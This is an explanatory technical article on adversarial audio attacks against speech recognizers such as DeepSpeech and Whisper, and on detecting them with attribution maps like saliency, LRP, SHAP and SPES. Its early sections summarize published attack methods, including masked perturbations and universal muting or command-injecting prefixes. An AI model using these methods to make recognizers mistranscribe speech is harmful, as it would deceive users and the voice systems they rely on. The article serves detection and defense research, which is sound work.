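# Using attribution maps to flag adversarial audio inputs in speech recognition

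## What is an adversarial audio input?

An adversarial audio input is a recording that somebody has deliberately altered so that a speech recognizer mistranscribes it while a human listener notices little or nothing. A speech recognizer, or automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns recorded speech into text for uses such as voice assistants, live captions and automatic meeting notes. Karla Markert, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, gives the example of a file in which a person hears "good morning" and the recognizer outputs "delete all data". Researchers have tried many ways to detect such files. Some have proposed using attribution maps, which are arrays of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output, in the hope that a manipulated recording produces an unusual pattern.

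### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At the usual rate of 16,000 samples a second, a three-second command contains 48,000 samples. A few recognizers use this list directly, but most first cut it into frames, which are slices tens of milliseconds long, and compute how much energy each frame has at each frequency. A neural network then turns this input into probabilities for characters or pieces of words, and a decoding step uses them to choose a text.

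DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recognizer that Mozilla released in 2017, first reduces each frame of audio to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the frame's spectrum. According to the documentation of OpenVINO, a toolkit for running neural networks, version 0.6.1 uses 26 coefficients per frame. The documentation also says that the network receives each frame together with the nine before it and the nine after it, for a total of 494 numbers. A recurrent layer carries information from frame to frame. For each frame, the network then assigns a probability to each of 29 symbols, which include the letters, the space and a "blank" that means no new character.

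Speech has far more frames than letters, so the decoder has to shrink the result. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, explain the rule that DeepSpeech uses, connectionist temporal classification (CTC): merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. The frame sequence c, c, blank, a, t, t becomes "cat". Many other sequences shrink to "cat" as well. The probability of a single sequence is the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the probability of the word is the sum over all the sequences that shrink to it. The simplest decoder just takes the likeliest symbol in each frame. A better one, beam search, keeps several candidate texts alive at once and can consult a language model, a separate component that rates how plausible a string of words is. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* illustrates this with "the cat has tiny", after which the language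 model favors "paws" over the identical-sounding "pause". Adding the language model cut DeepSpeech's word error rate on a standard test of clean read speech from 16% to 6.5%. (Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Insertions can push it above 100%.)

DeepSpeech has been discontinued, according to the repository of Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech*, which became read-only on 19 June 2025. Thiele (2021) had already called it unmaintained in a forum reply in *Getting error while working with API*. It still matters here because so much of the early research on audio attacks used it.

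*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, an OpenAI model trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments and converts each into a grid called a log-Mel spectrogram. The grid has 80 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, and each column covers a 25-millisecond window. An encoder processes the whole grid. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on the audio and the tokens already written. Some tokens represent no sound and instead mark the start of the transcript, the language, the task (transcribing or translating) or the end. Transcription stops when the decoder produces the end token.

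Each character that DeepSpeech outputs is tied to a frame of audio, while a Whisper token is not tied to any frame and can depend on any part of the 30 seconds of audio. Both designs can be manipulated, though by rather different methods.

### What an attacker changes

Engineers train a recognizer by adjusting the network's internal weights until it transcribes a fixed set of recordings correctly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a recording until the network transcribes it incorrectly. The signal added to the recording is called the perturbation. The attacker has to balance keeping the perturbation small against bringing the recognizer's output closer to the output they want.

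An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong transcript. Carlini and Wagner considered that goal mostly uninteresting for speech, since turning "sentence" into "sentense" barely helps an attacker. Their own attack was targeted, meaning the recognizer had to output the exact phrase the attacker chose. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, picked ten wrong phrases for each, and succeeded against DeepSpeech in every case. On average, the perturbation's highest peak was 31 decibels below the speech's, or about one thirty-fifth as tall. They could also make the recognizer transcribe classical music as a sentence and speech as silence. In all these tests, they fed the files straight into the recognizer rather than playing them through a loudspeaker.

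That perturbation runs through the entire recording at a low, fairly even level, and people can hear it if they listen for it. Later attackers put the noise where people are least likely to hear it. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking, which MP3 compression uses to discard parts of the signal that listeners wouldn't hear. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the MP3 hearing thresholds to decide how much noise they could add at each moment and frequency. They attacked Kaldi, a recognizer of an older hybrid type in which a network estimates speech sounds and a separate graph search assembles them into words. They succeeded in up to 98% of cases. Listeners transcribed the original words from the altered files as accurately as from unaltered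 ones, and none of them made out the hidden command.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked Lingvo, a Google recognizer that used an end-to-end neural network. All 1,000 of their altered recordings produced exactly the intended sentence, although Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error. They also tested whether the changes were inaudible more carefully than most. Listeners who heard one clip at a time reported background noise in 19% of clean clips, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made by Carlini and Wagner's method. When listeners compared a clean clip with its masked version, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so "inaudible" slightly overstates the result. The attacks were harder to hide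 when the sound had to cross a room. In simulated rooms, the masked attacks failed every time. Versions built to survive echo worked about half the time but sounded noisy to 83% of listeners, against 6% for clean clips in that test.

A third design leaves the speech untouched and puts a short burst of sound in front of it. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a 0.64-second segment for each of eight Whisper models that makes the decoder produce the end token immediately, leaving the transcript empty. Each segment is universal, meaning that it works on speech the attacker has never heard. The segments produced empty transcripts for over 97% of test recordings, while equally long bursts of random noise had no effect. Most of the failures were on long recordings, and even their transcripts were much shorter than usual. Raina and colleagues also used saliency, a simple attribution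 method, to examine which part of the audio drove the muted output.

The placement of an attack matters a good deal when trying to detect it with an attribution map. A prefix occupies only a known segment of about half a second. Noise across the whole recording affects every frame, and masked noise is designed to sit in the same places as the loudest speech.

### What an attacker knows

The attacks described so far are white-box: the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how a tiny change to any sample would shift the output. A black-box attacker can only submit recordings and read the transcripts. Many products allow only this kind of access, but that protects them only partly, because an attacker can build the attack on a public model and hope that it transfers. Speech attacks transfer poorly compared with image attacks, according to Markert. Wong and Shen (2025), in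 *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found an extreme case. A muting segment trained on Whisper's small English model silenced that model on about 95% of samples but never silenced the tiny model, and a segment trained on the tiny model had no muting effect on the small one. They tested only those two sizes. Many services run an open recognizer unchanged, so an attacker may have the right weights anyway.

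Attackers also differ in what they know. Carlini and Wagner had the full recording and could work on it for an hour, while an attacker disrupting a live conversation has to act before the words are spoken. An attacker may also know about the detector and design the attack to evade it, which is called an adaptive attack.

Training on more and noisier data has not solved the problem. A recognizer that copes well with natural noise can still fail against deliberately optimized noise (*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, 2026). In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked live speech using only what the speaker had said up to that point. They raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used recognizer, from about 2% to 35.6% with a perturbation carrying one hundredth of the energy of the speech it covered. In October 2026, Liu, Innuganti and Yan reported a universal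 prefix attack in *GhostPrefix*. They tested it on 13 open recognizers, including some of the same types as DeepSpeech (CTC) and Whisper (encoder-decoder). A prefix of about one second inserted a misleading phrase ahead of the real speech in 97.6% of attempts and replaced the transcript with a chosen text in 93.4%. When the prefixes were played through a loudspeaker, these rates were still 91.5% and 89.5% respectively. Seven years earlier, Qin and colleagues' full-sentence attacks had worked only in simulation.

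### Detecting, resisting and repairing

A defender can try to make the recognizer give the right transcript despite the attack. One way is adversarial training, which adds attacked recordings to the training data. Another is to repair the sound before transcription, by filtering it or running it through a model that removes perturbations. Wong and Shen tried some simple repairs on the muting attack and found that a filter that removes high frequencies weakened it, while a standard telephone compression scheme had no effect. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* that both approaches often make the recognizer worse on benign inputs (unmanipulated recordings), and that adversarial training needs a lot of computation.

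A detector only labels the input benign or adversarial. It leaves the transcript alone, so someone still has to decide whether to discard the command, ask the speaker to repeat it or call in a person. Methods based on attribution maps are detectors in this sense. Some techniques can both protect the recognizer and detect attacks. Pizarro and colleagues observed that attacks tend to fail when the rounding changes, so they run the same recognizer at several levels of numerical precision. Picking the precision at random for each input makes the recognizer harder to fool, and comparing the transcripts from different precisions gives a detector.

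### Scoring a detector

Nearly every detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A sound way to choose the threshold is to use only benign recordings to set it at a tolerable false-positive rate, then measure how many attacks the detector catches. Choosing it on the attacked test recordings would make the results look better than they are. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) follows this procedure in a related task, checking whether a voice belongs to the expected person. Its detector compares the verification score before and after a repair step and treats a large difference as a sign of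 attack.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, can be misleading because it depends on the proportion of inputs that are attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign recordings. On a test set that is half attacks, its accuracy is 97%. If a voice service receives 100,000 recordings, of which ten are attacks, the same detector catches nine or ten of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. A detector that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate on those recordings.

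To avoid committing to one threshold, researchers often plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) summarizes it in one number, equal to the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that a real service needs. For example, if the scores of benign and adversarial inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of attacks when it may wrongly flag 1% of benign recordings.

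## How is an attribution map computed for a speech recognizer?

To make an attribution map, a researcher picks one number the recognizer computes, such as the probability of the letter "d" at a certain frame, and scores every part of the input by its effect on that number. The scores have the same layout as the input, so they can be shown over a spectrogram as a heatmap. Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (Markert, Parracone and colleagues, 2022) adapted three of them to DeepSpeech: saliency maps, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP. Each defines "effect" differently, and in the small example network below, they rank the same two inputs in different orders.

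In the formulas, $x$ is the input to one decision of the network, and $x_j$ is one entry of $x$ (in DeepSpeech, one coefficient of one frame). The symbol to explain is $c$, and $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for $c$.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each entry by the size of a derivative:

$$A_j=\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The derivative is the rate at which the score changes when $x_j$ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. Engineers use the same calculation in training to get derivatives with respect to the weights, but here it continues down to the input. White-box attackers also use derivatives with respect to the input.

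The absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether a coefficient supports the symbol or counts against it. The map also doesn't directly account for the coefficient's size. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls such methods local, because they describe what a tiny change would do. A global method describes how much a feature contributes compared with some baseline, such as zero.

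Markert and colleagues define $S_c$ as a probability, which makes the overall strength of maps harder to compare, because a probability close to 1 changes little when the network's raw score for the symbol changes. The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to that score is $S_c(1-S_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Other things being equal, a saliency map is therefore about 25 times weaker at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. Computing the map from the raw score instead avoids this.

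### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the score itself. The chosen output unit starts with a relevance equal to its score, and all other output units start with zero. LRP then works backward through the network, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. Ideally, the relevances in every layer, including the input, add up to the output score.

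The standard form of the epsilon rule, which Markert and colleagues used, is:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}+b_j+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}+b_j\right)}\;R_j$$

$R_i$ is the relevance of unit $i$, and $R_j$ is the already known relevance of a unit $j$ in the next layer up. The contribution $z_{ij}$ is the activation of $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The sum over $i'$ covers all the units that feed $j$, and the bias $b_j$ is a constant added to their total. The small positive number $\epsilon$ pushes the denominator away from zero, because contributions that nearly cancel would otherwise produce very large relevances.

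The formula printed by Markert and colleagues differs in two places. It multiplies the denominator by $1+\epsilon$, which doesn't stop it from approaching zero, and it puts the bias inside the sum, which counts the bias once for every input. They ran LRP through an existing software library, DeepExplain, so the errors are probably only in the notation.

A small network shows how the rule works. It has two inputs, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, two hidden units, one output and no biases. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

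- Hidden unit $h_1$ has weights 3 and 0.5. It gets 3 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, in total 4.
- Hidden unit $h_2$ has weights −2 and 2. It gets −2 from $x_1$ and 4 from $x_2$, in total 2.
- The output has weights 2 and 1. It gets 8 from $h_1$ and 2 from $h_2$, in total 10.

We first set $\epsilon$ to zero. The output's relevance is 10. Since $h_1$ contributed 8 of it and $h_2$ contributed 2, those are their relevances. Three quarters of the total in $h_1$ came from $x_1$, so $x_1$ receives 6 of the 8 units of relevance and $x_2$ receives 2. The relevance of $h_2$ splits in the ratio −2 to 4, so $x_1$ receives −2 and $x_2$ receives 4. In total, $x_1$ receives 4 and $x_2$ receives 6, and the relevances in each layer sum to 10.

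With $\epsilon=0.1$, relevance sums to 9.90 in the hidden layer and 9.61 at the inputs (3.91 and 5.70), because each division loses a little. With the $\epsilon=0.0001$ that Markert and colleagues used, the total loss is about 0.0004. Biases also cause losses, because their share of the relevance never reaches an input.

The derivatives of this output are 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so a saliency map would rank $x_1$ first, whereas LRP ranks $x_2$ first. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 4 and 6, the same values as LRP. Ancona and colleagues proved that this product matches the LRP result for any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, provided $\epsilon$ is negligible.

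DeepSpeech is not such a network because its recurrent layer is an LSTM, which controls what it remembers by multiplying signals in "gates" that use a different, S-shaped function. In tests on images, Ancona and colleagues found that the plain epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps with that function, but they note that other researchers got useful maps from LSTMs after adjusting the rule. Markert and colleagues describe no adjustment, so there is some reason for caution about their LRP maps.

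The earliest well-documented use of LRP on speech was on networks that make one decision about a whole recording, an easier target than a speech recognizer, which makes a long series of decisions. For *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) made 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits zero to nine and released them as AudioMNIST. They trained one network on spectrograms and another on raw waveforms, then tested whether the waveform network depended on the samples that LRP marked as relevant. Setting 1% of the samples to zero lowered its accuracy at naming digits from 92.5% to 92% when they chose samples at random, to 85% when they chose the loudest, and to 77% when they chose the most relevant. Relevance was therefore a better guide than loudness to which samples the network depended on.

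### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME change the input, run the network again and observe how the output changes, without using the network's internals.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the input features and the payout is the change in the output. A feature's contribution can depend on which other features are present, so the Shapley value averages over the possibilities:

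$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a subset that leaves out feature $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The output $f(S)$ is what the network gives when the features in $S$ keep their real values and all others have replacement values. Imagine switching the features from replacement to real values one at a time, in random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$, so $\phi_j$ is the average change in the output at the moment when $j$ gets switched. (Markert and colleagues print the weight as $1/(|S|\binom{n}{|S|})$. That is correct if $|S|$ counts feature $j$ itself. If it doesn't, the empty subset causes a division by zero.)

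In the small network, with zero as the replacement value, $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone gives an output of 6. Each input therefore adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 4 | 3 |
| LRP | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 5 | 5 |

These answers are all correct. The output is most sensitive to small changes in $x_1$, $x_2$ contributes more of the current score, and the two inputs are equally valuable when either might be missing. A recording's attribution map therefore depends on which method is chosen.

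A DeepSpeech decision has 494 features, and the number of possible subsets has 149 digits. That is too many to evaluate, so Markert and colleagues estimated the values by random sampling. A simple version starts from the replacement values, switches the features to their real values one at a time in random order, records the change in output after each switch, and averages over many orders. Each order takes 495 runs of the network, so a hundred orders would take 49,500 runs to explain one decision about one frame.

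The replacement values also affect the map. Part of a picture can be replaced with a gray patch, but MFCCs have no obvious neutral value. Markert and colleagues used the median values of frames that DeepSpeech had transcribed as letters, and they suspected that this choice caused the clear difference between letters and spaces in their SHAP maps.

LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts hidden, then fits a simple linear model to the outputs. It looks for weights $w_j$ that minimize

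$$\sum_m \pi_m\Bigl(y_m-w_0-\sum_j w_j z_{mj}\Bigr)^2$$

where $z_{mj}$ is 1 if part $j$ is still audible in copy $m$ and 0 if it is hidden, $y_m$ is the output for that copy, and $\pi_m$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The constant $w_0$ is the model's output with everything hidden, and the weights $w_j$ are the attribution scores.

*Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) applied LIME and two related masking methods to DeepSpeech, the older recognizer Sphinx, and Google's online service. The researchers cut each recording into 32-millisecond slices and made 100 copies with random slices silenced. LIME needs a number to fit, but these systems return text, so the researchers marked each copy's transcript as correct or incorrect based on its similarity to the original transcript. This let them explain a system's output without access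 to its internals.

The resulting explanation is coarse. A four-second clip has 125 slices, more than the number of copies, so the fit can't estimate each weight precisely. The similarity threshold also matters. When Wu and colleagues allowed no change in the transcript, one of their masking methods had to keep 92% of the slices on average to reproduce it. A map that marks nearly every slice as necessary isn't much help in finding anything unusual.

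### From one frame to a whole recording

DeepSpeech makes a prediction for every frame of audio, so it needs a separate attribution map for each frame, whereas an image classifier makes one prediction per image and needs only one map. A recording of 150 frames produces 150 maps, each covering a window of 19 frames by 26 coefficients, for a total of 74,100 scores. Because neighboring windows overlap, the same frame appears in up to 19 maps.

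Let $A^{i}_{d,k}$ be the score of coefficient $k$ in the frame $d$ places after frame $i$, for the decision at frame $i$. The offset $d$ runs from −9 to 9. Markert and colleagues proposed three ways to reduce this stack to a picture of the recording:

- **One relative frame.** Fix $d$ and plot $A^{i}_{d,k}$ for every $i$. With $d=0$, the plot shows how each frame affected the decision about itself.
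- **A frame's effects.** For a frame $t$, add its scores from all the decisions that used it: $\sum_d A^{t-d}_{d,k}$.
- **A window's total.** For the decision at frame $i$, add the scores of all the frames in its window: $\sum_d A^{i}_{d,k}$.

The published formula for a frame's effects shifts the decision and the position in the window in the same direction. This tracks a single frame only if the window is ordered from latest to earliest, so the formula above reverses one of these shifts.

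The distinction matters when something odd, such as a click, happens at one moment in the recording. Adding up a frame's effects puts the click's influence at the time of the click. Adding up each window's scores spreads that influence over as many as 19 decisions, but shows it above the letters it affected. In both cases, positive and negative scores from LRP or SHAP can cancel in the sum, but saliency scores can't because they are never negative.

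None of these pictures includes what the recurrent layer carries over from frames before the window.

Markert and colleagues computed attribution maps for 360 benign recordings from Common Voice. Saliency was strongest for the lowest MFCCs and some of the highest, while LRP assigned most of the relevance to the lowest ten. SHAP scores were spread evenly across the coefficients. With both saliency and LRP, frames nine to fourteen of the window scored higher than the first eight. They suggest that the recurrent layer already holds information about the past, so the upcoming frames add more new information. They also computed maps for adversarial inputs and saw differences by eye, but did not measure a detection rate.

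### Which output to explain

If an attack makes a recognizer transcribe "good morning" as "delete all data", a defender can compute a map for the "d" that the network output at some frame, but computing one for the correct "g" requires knowing or guessing what the person said. In practice, a detector therefore computes maps for the recognizer's actual output, which for an adversarial input is the attacker's phrase.

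The map depends on which output it explains, even when the audio stays the same. Becker and colleagues gave one spectrogram of a spoken "zero" to a network that names the digit and to another that names the speaker's gender, and LRP marked different areas. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that LRP also produces a separate set of scores for each possible class within a single network. For DeepSpeech, a defender could compute 29 maps per frame, one for each symbol, and compare the winning symbol's map with the runner-up's. Many frames produce only the blank, and it isn't obvious whether a defender should count their maps.

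One way around this is to explain the probability that CTC gives to the whole transcript, which produces a single gradient for the entire recording. If the attack succeeded, the resulting map still explains the attacker's phrase. None of these maps covers anything after the network, so they can't show why the language model replaced one word with another.

### Recognizers that write token by token

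For Whisper and similar encoder-decoder models, a map of the audio covers only part of the input to each decision, because the earlier tokens count as well. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, developed a masking method that scores both. For each token in the transcript it works as follows:

1. An image-processing algorithm divides the spectrogram into small patches whose elements are close together and have similar energy. It does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. (Above 7.5 seconds the number stops growing.)
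2. The method makes 20,000 copies of the spectrogram and hides each patch with a probability of one half, by setting it to the recording's average energy.
3. The recognizer processes each copy, with the earlier tokens held fixed. The method compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after masking.
4. Each element of the spectrogram gets the average size of the change over all the copies in which it was hidden.
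5. The method repeats the procedure for the text, with 2,000 copies in which it blanks out some of the earlier tokens at random.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$r=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ ranges over the tokens in the recognizer's vocabulary, $p(v)$ is a token's probability with the full input, and $q(v)$ is its probability with the masked input. If masking doesn't change these probabilities, $r$ is zero. A final step rescales the audio and text scores to a common range from 0 to 1, so a user can see which mattered more for a given token.

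The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a defender doesn't have to decide which token is correct at a given position. But every map after the first still depends on the recognizer's earlier tokens, which for an adversarial input are part of the attacker's sentence.

Fucci and colleagues tested SPES by deleting the highest-scoring parts of the spectrogram, 5% at a time, and tracking how fast the word error rate rose. They scored each map by the area under this curve, which is higher when the map better identifies the parts of the spectrogram that the transcription depends on. SPES scored 92.5. Masking single spectrogram elements instead of patches scored 71.4, and measuring only the drop in the chosen token's probability, instead of the KL divergence, scored 87.4. Using 1,000 masks instead of 20,000 lowered the SPES score to 75.2, or to 79.7 when the patches were also much larger. Most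 of the computation is therefore hard to avoid, at least if the map is to show fine detail.

They ran SPES on their own recognizer, which has 113 million parameters, partly to keep the computation manageable, and didn't run it on Whisper. Their maps of ordinary speech look sensible. Punctuation tends to have scattered audio scores, as expected, since nobody pronounces it, and for a closing bracket the highest-scoring earlier token was often the opening bracket.

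*Echoes of Phonetics* (2025), a follow-up study by Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, describes normal maps in more detail. They ran SPES on the same type of recognizer with read English sentences and kept the top 3% of each map. Vowels are recognizable by formants, the frequencies at which the mouth and throat resonate. In men's speech, the marked areas included the first formant in 71% of cases and the second in 74%, but the fourth in only 29%. For "sh" they included the loudest frequency about three quarters of the time, and for "f", which has no clear peak, 20% of the time in men and 8% in women. A detector that required a clear pattern for every sound would therefore have trouble with an ordinary "f". The study also covers only the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that the recognizer transcribed without error, so it doesn't show how maps look for errors that weren't caused by an attack, which a detector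 will often have to handle.

A much cheaper source of scores already exists inside these recognizers. When the decoder writes a token, components called attention heads assign a weight to each frame of the encoded audio, and the weights of each head add up to one. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, turn the weights into a map with a method that they named LEAF-X. For each head, they calculate the entropy $H$ of its weights, which is low if the head concentrates on a few frames and high if it spreads over many. With $T$ frames, the head then gets an influence of

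$$w=\left(1-\frac{H}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting, usually 1, that controls how strongly the method favors focused heads. A head that spreads evenly over all the frames gets 0, and one that looks at a single frame gets 1. With 1,000 frames, a head that spreads evenly over ten of them gets two thirds. LEAF-X averages the heads of each layer with these weights and combines the layers, which gives every token a list of scores over the frames that adds up to one. The paper leaves the exact rule for combining layers open.

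Two optional steps account for how attention affects the output. One multiplies each attention weight by the absolute value of the token probability's derivative with respect to that weight, so that attention with little effect on the probability counts for less. The other turns off attention to the audio in one layer at a time and gives more weight to layers where this makes the token less likely.

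On Whisper's large-v3 model, LEAF-X's highest-scoring frames matched the true position of the word better (an overlap score of 0.72) than SHAP's (0.58) or LIME's (0.55). A rival attention-based method scored 0.73. Ranjan and colleagues also describe tokens with little or no support in the audio, such as words the recognizer made up, whose scores spread over many frames. A detector might be able to use that spread, but they give examples rather than counts and didn't test adversarial inputs. A high weight on a frame also doesn't guarantee that the sound at that moment was responsible, because Whisper's encoder mixes information from the whole 30 seconds before the decoder attends to it.

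### Cost and access

A detector has to run on every recording, so the compute needed for each map matters more than it does for a researcher studying a few examples. Attribution methods differ enormously in how much compute they need.

| Method | What it needs | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, LRP | The network's internals | One forward and one backward pass per explained output |
| SHAP by sampling, on DeepSpeech | Symbol probabilities | 495 forward passes per random order, for each frame |
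| LIME and related methods (Wu and colleagues) | Transcripts | 100 masked copies per recording |
| SPES | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and access to the earlier tokens | 20,000 masked spectrograms and 2,000 masked texts |
| LEAF-X, basic form | Attention weights | One forward pass |
| LEAF-X, full form | The network's internals | One backward pass per token, and up to one extra forward pass per token and layer |

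Even fast methods such as saliency and LRP need 150 backward passes to explain every frame of a 150-frame recording, although many of them can run in parallel. Markert and colleagues didn't recommend a method but leaned toward LRP because it is fast and gives detailed maps. SPES is much slower, and its running time grows with the square of the recording's length. Using it on live traffic would multiply the computation needed for transcription by thousands.

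A company that runs its own recognizer can use any of these methods because it has access to the model's internals. A customer of another company's service can only mask the audio and resubmit it, as Wu and colleagues did with Google's, and has to pay for a hundred extra transcriptions each time.

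## Why might an attack change the map?

A perturbation that listeners barely notice could still change an attribution map, for at least four reasons. The attack may exploit features that the recognizer relies on but that carry little speech energy. The altered recording may sit close to a decision boundary, where the recognizer switches from one output to another and derivatives can change quickly. The perturbation may add signal where ordinary recordings are silent. The transcript may also no longer match what a person can hear, so that high scores appear in unexpected parts of the recording. Whether these effects are visible depends partly on the attribution method.

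### A linear example

An illustrative model, far simpler than any speech recognizer, has three inputs and computes the score $S=w\cdot x$ with weights $w=(2,-1,0.5)$. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. The score rises most if each change has the same sign as its weight, so the attacker adds $(0.1,-0.1,0.1)$.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3) |
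| Score | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.2, 0.15) |

The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so an attack on the input leaves the gradient map unchanged. The gradient-times-input map changes because the input does. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the same map as gradient times input in a linear model, so its map changes too.

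A real attack also changes which output the defender explains. If a linear model had separate weights for each letter and an attack turned a "g" into a "d", the saliency map would switch from the weights for "g" to the weights for "d". But every benign "d" would have the same map, so the switch would not reveal the attack.

A pure saliency map can therefore reveal an attack only through the network's nonlinearity. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on the change for a one-layer model $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth curve. The gradient map is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and if the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, the map moves by at most

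$$\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

Here $H''$ is the curvature of $H$, which is zero for a straight line. Even if $H$ is curved, this map keeps the proportions of $w$ and changes only in strength, so rescaling every map to the same total would erase the differences between them.

The pattern itself changes only if some hidden units respond differently to the altered input. In the earlier small network with two inputs and two ReLU hidden units, the saliency scores are 4 and 3 while both units are on. At $x_1=1.45$ and $x_2=1.55$, the second unit is barely on. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 turns it off, and the scores change to 6 and 1, while the output rises only slightly, from 10.45 to 10.75. Maps from LRP and similar methods can also change in this way, as well as through the added signal itself.

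### Features that carry little speech energy

Training rewards a recognizer for using anything that helps predict the text, whether or not people can hear it. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, tested this on Kaldi. They removed the parts of the test recordings that a model of human hearing classed as inaudible, and the word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. So Kaldi depends on sound that people can't hear, although part of the rise may be due to gaps left by the filter, which were absent from Kaldi's training data. A version trained on filtered recordings had an error rate of 6.50%, which suggests that the inaudible parts contain little information that the audible parts lack.

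Inaudible features make an attack easier to hide, but an attack can succeed without them. Filtering them out stopped an attacker who kept hiding noise below the hearing thresholds. An attacker who took the filter into account still succeeded on all 50 test recordings, but with louder noise. The speech was on average 3.4 decibels stronger than the noise, compared with 8.7 decibels for hidden attacks on the ordinary Kaldi.

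If this explanation is right, the map of an adversarial input should show extra relevance in quiet regions. That would stand out if maps of ordinary speech mostly marked loud regions, and to some extent they do. A "t" consists of an often silent closure followed by a release, which is a burst of noise. Fucci and colleagues found that their recognizer's highest scores covered the release of such consonants more fully than the closure. For "t", those scores included the burst's loudest frequency 73% of the time in men's speech and 79% in women's. This doesn't contradict the Kaldi result, because Fucci and colleagues kept only the top 3% of each map, which would hide a weak reliance on quiet features.

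Markert and colleagues found that gradient-based scores for attacks on DeepSpeech rose especially in the highest MFCCs. This is not direct evidence for the explanation, because high MFCCs describe fine detail in the shape of the spectrum, not its quiet regions.

### Closeness to a decision boundary

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation has little reason to continue once the recognizer outputs the target transcript, so the altered recording may end up just past the decision boundary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) conjecture in *ML-LOO* that attacks on images push them into an unstable region like this, which would explain why the attribution scores of attacked images were more spread out than those of ordinary ones. Saliency maps computed from probabilities would also tend to be stronger near the boundary, because the recognizer is less sure of the attacker's letters.

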